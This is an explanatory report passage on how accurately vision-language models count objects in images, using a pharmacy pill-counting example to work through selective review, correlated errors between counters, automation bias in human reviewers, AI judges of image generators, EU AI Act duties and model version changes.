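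Readers can use these rows to estimate the model's score on their own mix of pictures. If half of a shop's photographs are of the second kind and half are of the last, the shop could expect the model to be exactly right about 59% of the time. The average over all 652 pictures is about 80%, much higher than that shop should expect.

The table still leaves out some things a buyer might need. It doesn't separate the number of objects from how tightly they are packed. Gemini 3.7 Flash got all 12 pictures of touching dots right, so close packing alone doesn't seem to make it miscount, but 12 pictures of plain dots are little evidence of how it would do on crowded shelves. A fuller report would have rows for partly hidden objects, familiar things with an unusual number of parts, and pictures that contain none of the requested objects.

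The report should also give the test settings. For this table, the researchers asked for only a number, allowed no tools, set reasoning effort to low, and shrank any image longer than 1,024 pixels. They counted unreadable replies as wrong. Other settings could have produced different scores, as happened when GPT-5 mini ran without its hidden reasoning.

The report should also state the exact model version and the date, because the model may not stay available. On October 9, 2026, while Jia and colleagues were still revising their study, their provider withdrew Qwen3-VL-32B, and they had to leave it out of their last experiments.

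## How can people oversee a model with uneven competence?

Test results for each kind of picture let an operator decide which of a model's answers to accept and which to pass to a person. For example, a hospital pharmacy might use a model to count pills in 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show a single dose of two to ten pills and 100 show crowded trays of 8 to 80. The model might count 92% of the single-dose photographs and 51% of the tray photographs correctly. Those are Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates on Jia and colleagues' photographs, which mostly showed other objects, so a real pharmacy would have to measure the model's accuracy on its own photographs.

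The rates would also depend on the pills. In *Assessment of Pitfalls in an AI-Based Pill-Counting Application*, Tanamachi, Amemiya and Tomita (2025) tested a free Japanese phone app built only for counting pills. It recognized capsules but failed on see-through pills, on two tablets standing upright close together, and on some overlapping pairs. The researchers tried only three dietary supplements and give no error rates. They recommend that each pharmacy test a counter on the drugs it dispenses, which is sensible despite these limits.

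### Choosing what a person should check

Engineers call this arrangement selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself instead of passing on. Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which is their error rate when only an exact count is scored as correct.

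The pharmacy's model makes 900 × 0.08 = 72 errors on the sparse photographs and 100 × 0.49 = 49 on the dense ones, or 121 in all. If a person has time to count 100 photographs and never makes a mistake, the results depend on which 100 the person gets:

| What the person counts | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 121 | 12.1% |
| A random tenth | 90% | about 109 | 12.1% |
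| The dense photographs | 90% | 72 | 8.0% |

Checking a random tenth of the model's answers removes a tenth of the errors but doesn't make the unchecked answers any more reliable. If people instead count the objects in the most crowded photographs, the same number of checks removes four times as many errors.

This works only if someone can recognize the dense photographs in advance. Suppose a sorting program picks 100 photographs, and a share h of them are really dense. The person then finds 49 errors per hundred dense photographs and 8 per hundred sparse ones, which leaves

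121 − [49h + 8(1 − h)] = 113 − 41h

errors. A perfect sorter (h = 1) leaves 72. One that is right half the time leaves about 92, and one that picks at random (h = 0.1) leaves 109.

Even perfect sorting by density leaves most of the errors uncaught, because there are so many more sparse photographs than dense ones. A signal that detected the errors themselves could fill all 100 places with wrong answers and leave only 21 uncaught.

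The person won't always be right either. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people counted objects in AI-generated pictures. Two separate counts agreed on 67% of one generator's pictures and 32% of another's. On clean composite pictures of 12 to 30 objects, the two counts agreed on 94%, and 64 of 66 individual counts were exact. Pills on a plain tray are probably closer to the clean pictures. If the person miscounted one dense tray in ten, 82 errors would remain instead of 72.

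### What should trigger a review?

Operators can't use every possible signal, and some signals cost much more than others.

| Signal | Who can use it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Anyone | The model's first answer |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Anyone who can query the model | Several calls per photograph |
| Disagreement with a second kind of counter | Anyone who can run one | Another program to test and maintain |
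| Internal error probe | The developer, or anyone running an open model | Access to activations, and photographs with known counts |

Density is easy to estimate from the model's own answer, since Che and colleagues found that models can reliably tell orders of magnitude apart. The pharmacy could have a person check every photograph in which the model counts more than ten pills.

A pharmacy also knows how many pills there should be. If the model counts 29 and the prescription calls for 30, someone should check the count. The operator should leave the expected number out of the question, because a model that sees "30" might repeat it without counting.

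Comparing repeated answers can reveal some errors that density misses. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* compared several possible signals of correctness in three small open models. Agreement among ten answers was the best signal that didn't require access to the model's internals, but its correlation with correctness was only 0.43. The sharpness of the model's attention maps, which show which parts of the picture it draws information from, had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001), so a sharp map over the pills is no reason to trust the total.

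Small errors are the hardest to flag, which is a problem when a pharmacy needs to catch a single missing tablet. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) tested models on comparisons between two counts. When the counts differed by one, the uncertainty scores of GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen model couldn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores worked better when the counts differed by four or more.

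Asking for a range is no safer, at least with older models. Borszukovszki and colleagues collected 95% intervals from such models, and usually fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained the true number.

A detector offers a different kind of check. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) includes a photograph of 139 pills of many colors and two shapes. GPT-6 Sol alone counted 137, and the detector SAM 3 found 134 when prompted with "pill". Both were wrong, but a system that flags disagreements would have sent the photograph to a person. An agent that combined a general search with one for round pills got the correct count of 139. Its first attempt to merge the two sets of detections failed, and it caught the error only because the result was impossible. The researchers chose this example to explain their system, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

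Combining detectors also helped in *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection*. The combination got 93% of simulated doses right, while two single detectors got 73% and 77%.

Internal probes look promising, but they may detect something other than the error. According to *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, error detectors trained on the vision encoder probably recognize complex scenes, in which the model makes more mistakes. A pharmacy that used one would probably be measuring how crowded each image is. Probes on the language part did better in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. In two of the three models, a probe gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 95% of the time. The test used yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, so the figure may not hold for counts.

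Some systems look for bad images before they count anything. In *Foundation model cascades enable zero-shot microscopy image analysis for cell therapy manufacturing*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check microscope images of immune cells for contamination and other serious problems, and stop if it found any. With a bare instruction, it caught 98% of the bad images, but only about one alert in five was correct, and it would have stopped nearly every image for a person to check. After the researchers described what normal and abnormal images look like, it caught 95%, and about four alerts in five were correct.

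### When two counters share an error

Suppose the pharmacy adds a second counter that is also right on 92% of the sparse photographs, and sends every disagreement to a person. If the two make mistakes independently, they disagree on at least 132 of the 900 photographs, and the person corrects at least 66 of the model's 72 errors.

Now suppose that when the model is wrong, the second counter gives the same wrong number half the time. The two disagree on only about 72 photographs, and 36 errors go undetected. The pharmacist sees fewer alarms and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

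Similar models probably share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. But choosing the second model from another company may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

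These studies didn't test counting, but the five models that gave the same wrong answer about the five-legged puma came from three companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that such errors are hard to find without knowing the right answer, because models that consistently make the same mistake produce no contradiction to detect.

A detector should have different weaknesses from a language model, since it wouldn't be biased toward four legs in the same way. But different designs don't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge on grading tasks and found that they were often wrong on the same cases.

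An answer key can contain the same errors as the system being tested. In Chen, Lee and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct cell counts were off by an average of 12% to 16% on images with dozens to hundreds of cells. The error fell to between 9% and 10% when an earlier version of SAM outlined the cells and the system gave Gemini their measurements. But the researchers had also used SAM to find candidate cells for the answer key before labeling them by hand, so any cell that SAM missed was missing from both the system's count and the answer key.

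Whether the system in the same study passes depends on the tolerance an operator chooses. The researchers write that validated methods typically accept a coefficient of variation of up to 10%, which they convert to an average error of around 14%. For unbiased errors that follow a bell curve, a 10% coefficient of variation corresponds to an average error of about 8%. The system easily passes with the 14% limit but narrowly fails with the 8% limit.

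### What happens when a person checks?

People who see a model's answer tend to move toward it. When this leads them to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected, it is called automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases, experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one the AI suggested. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

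The effect can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, so radiologists may respond differently to a system they use every day.

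Pharmacists have taken part in similar studies, though the task was recognizing the right drug, not counting pills. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists decide whether photographs of filled bottles matched a reference image. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8%, or 96.1% if the display also showed how certain the AI was. False alarms made them less accurate. They accepted 94.6% of correct drugs on their own, but only 81.2% when the AI wrongly advised rejection, or 86.2% if they could see its uncertainty.

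The AI's most dangerous error is approving the wrong drug. Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty caught 83.3% of these errors, and those who didn't caught 76.7%. Each group had 15 pharmacists who saw only two such cases each, so the difference is 25 errors caught versus 23, out of 30. This is weak evidence for the researchers' description of the uncertainty display as a safeguard. The results on false alarms are stronger evidence that the display helps, because they are based on far more decisions.

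People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it is hard to reduce. A pharmacist who reviews the dense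 trays will find that about half of the model's totals are wrong, which should keep them alert. Someone checking the totals of a model that is 99% accurate will be much more likely to miss an occasional mistake.

The reviewer can avoid some of this by counting the pills before seeing the model's number. A program then compares the two counts, and the reviewer recounts if they differ. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, cite one study in which physicians did better when advice came after their own diagnosis, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely changed their minds. In their experiment with 50 pharmacists, the AI gave an alert only when its answer differed from the pharmacist's, and pharmacists lost the most trust when the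 alert was wrong. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, but pharmacists who get too many false alarms may start ignoring the alerts.

An operator can check whether review is working by keeping records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends saving the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that someone can look for cases where a correct first decision became a wrong final one. Some models can also put a numbered tag on each object they count, which would let a supervisor see which pill the model missed.

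### When a model checks other models' pictures

Developers also use vision-language models to judge whether an image generator drew what the user asked for. Miscounting makes this oversight unreliable, because the judging model can approve an image with the wrong number of objects or reject a correct one.

For *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two image generators to make 6,240 pictures of things such as chairs, drawers and clover leaves. One of the researchers decided whether each picture showed the requested number. When open models judged a sample of 2,280 pictures, every combination of model and instructions they tried understated the difference between the two generators, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four setups they tested ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from the human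 judgments.

The narrowing is easy to explain. Suppose a judge rejects a share m of the correct pictures and passes a share f of the wrong ones. A generator that succeeds at rate s then gets a score of s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f, so the gap between two generators becomes

(s₁ − s₂)(1 − m − f).

If m and f are both 15%, a true gap of 40 points appears as 28 points. If these error rates are the same for each generator's pictures, the errors alone can reverse a ranking only when the judge is worse than chance.

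The instructions also affected the models' answers. One model correctly counted the six drawers of a dresser when asked only for a number, but rejected the same picture when it could also call pictures invalid. Newer models still made mistakes. GPT-5.5, for example, gave the right number of leaflets for only about 60% of the countable clover pictures. A judge's average score can also match the human average even when the two disagree about individual pictures, because wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out.

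Model judges can still be useful. *FineGRAIN* (2025) found that they struggle with many of the same things as image generators but generally fail less often. A developer should have people check a sample of each generator's pictures before relying on a judge to rank the generators.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing unexpected behavior, overriding its output and staying aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

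The provider of the pharmacy's model could truthfully state an accuracy of 87.9%, and Article 15 doesn't explicitly require separate figures for sparse and dense photographs. But Article 13 requires the instructions to describe circumstances that affect accuracy, so a provider who knew that accuracy fell to 51% on crowded trays would have trouble justifying leaving this out.

None of these duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A pill counter would probably be high-risk only if it were classed as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A program that counts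 warehouse stock would probably not be high-risk.

### Does the map go out of date?

A serious objection to relying on a map of a model's strengths is that a developer can replace the model at any time, and the map may be wrong for the new one. A new version may count worse, as GPT-5.2 did in one comparison with GPT-5, or much better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on dense pictures.

Statistical guarantees don't solve the problem. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes how to use cases with known answers to choose a threshold for accepting answers, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability. The guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and the system treats them the same way. A new model breaks that condition, and a new camera or brand of see-through capsule can too.

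Some findings about where a model is reliable stay true longer than others. All nine models in Jia and colleagues' study did worse on crowded photographs than on sparse ones, so a pharmacy can reasonably expect the same of its next model. The pharmacy can't assume that accuracy will fall at the same point, or that the new model will still answer zero when a tray is empty.

The pharmacy should therefore keep a private set of its own photographs with known counts, and test both the old and new models on it before switching. It should also rerun the test after changing the prompt or the reasoning effort, since either can change the counts. If the provider allows it, the pharmacy can stay on a fixed version until the tests are done. A related rule in the AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system.

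Random checks are useful between tests. They catch few errors, but they show whether the error rate among accepted answers has changed. Suppose a person counts 100 randomly chosen photographs from the 900 that the pharmacy normally accepts, and the pharmacy investigates if the model got 14 or more wrong. If the model's error rate is still 8%, a check leads to an investigation about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 16%, a check does so about 75% of the time, and at least one of two checks on separate batches does so about 94% of the time.
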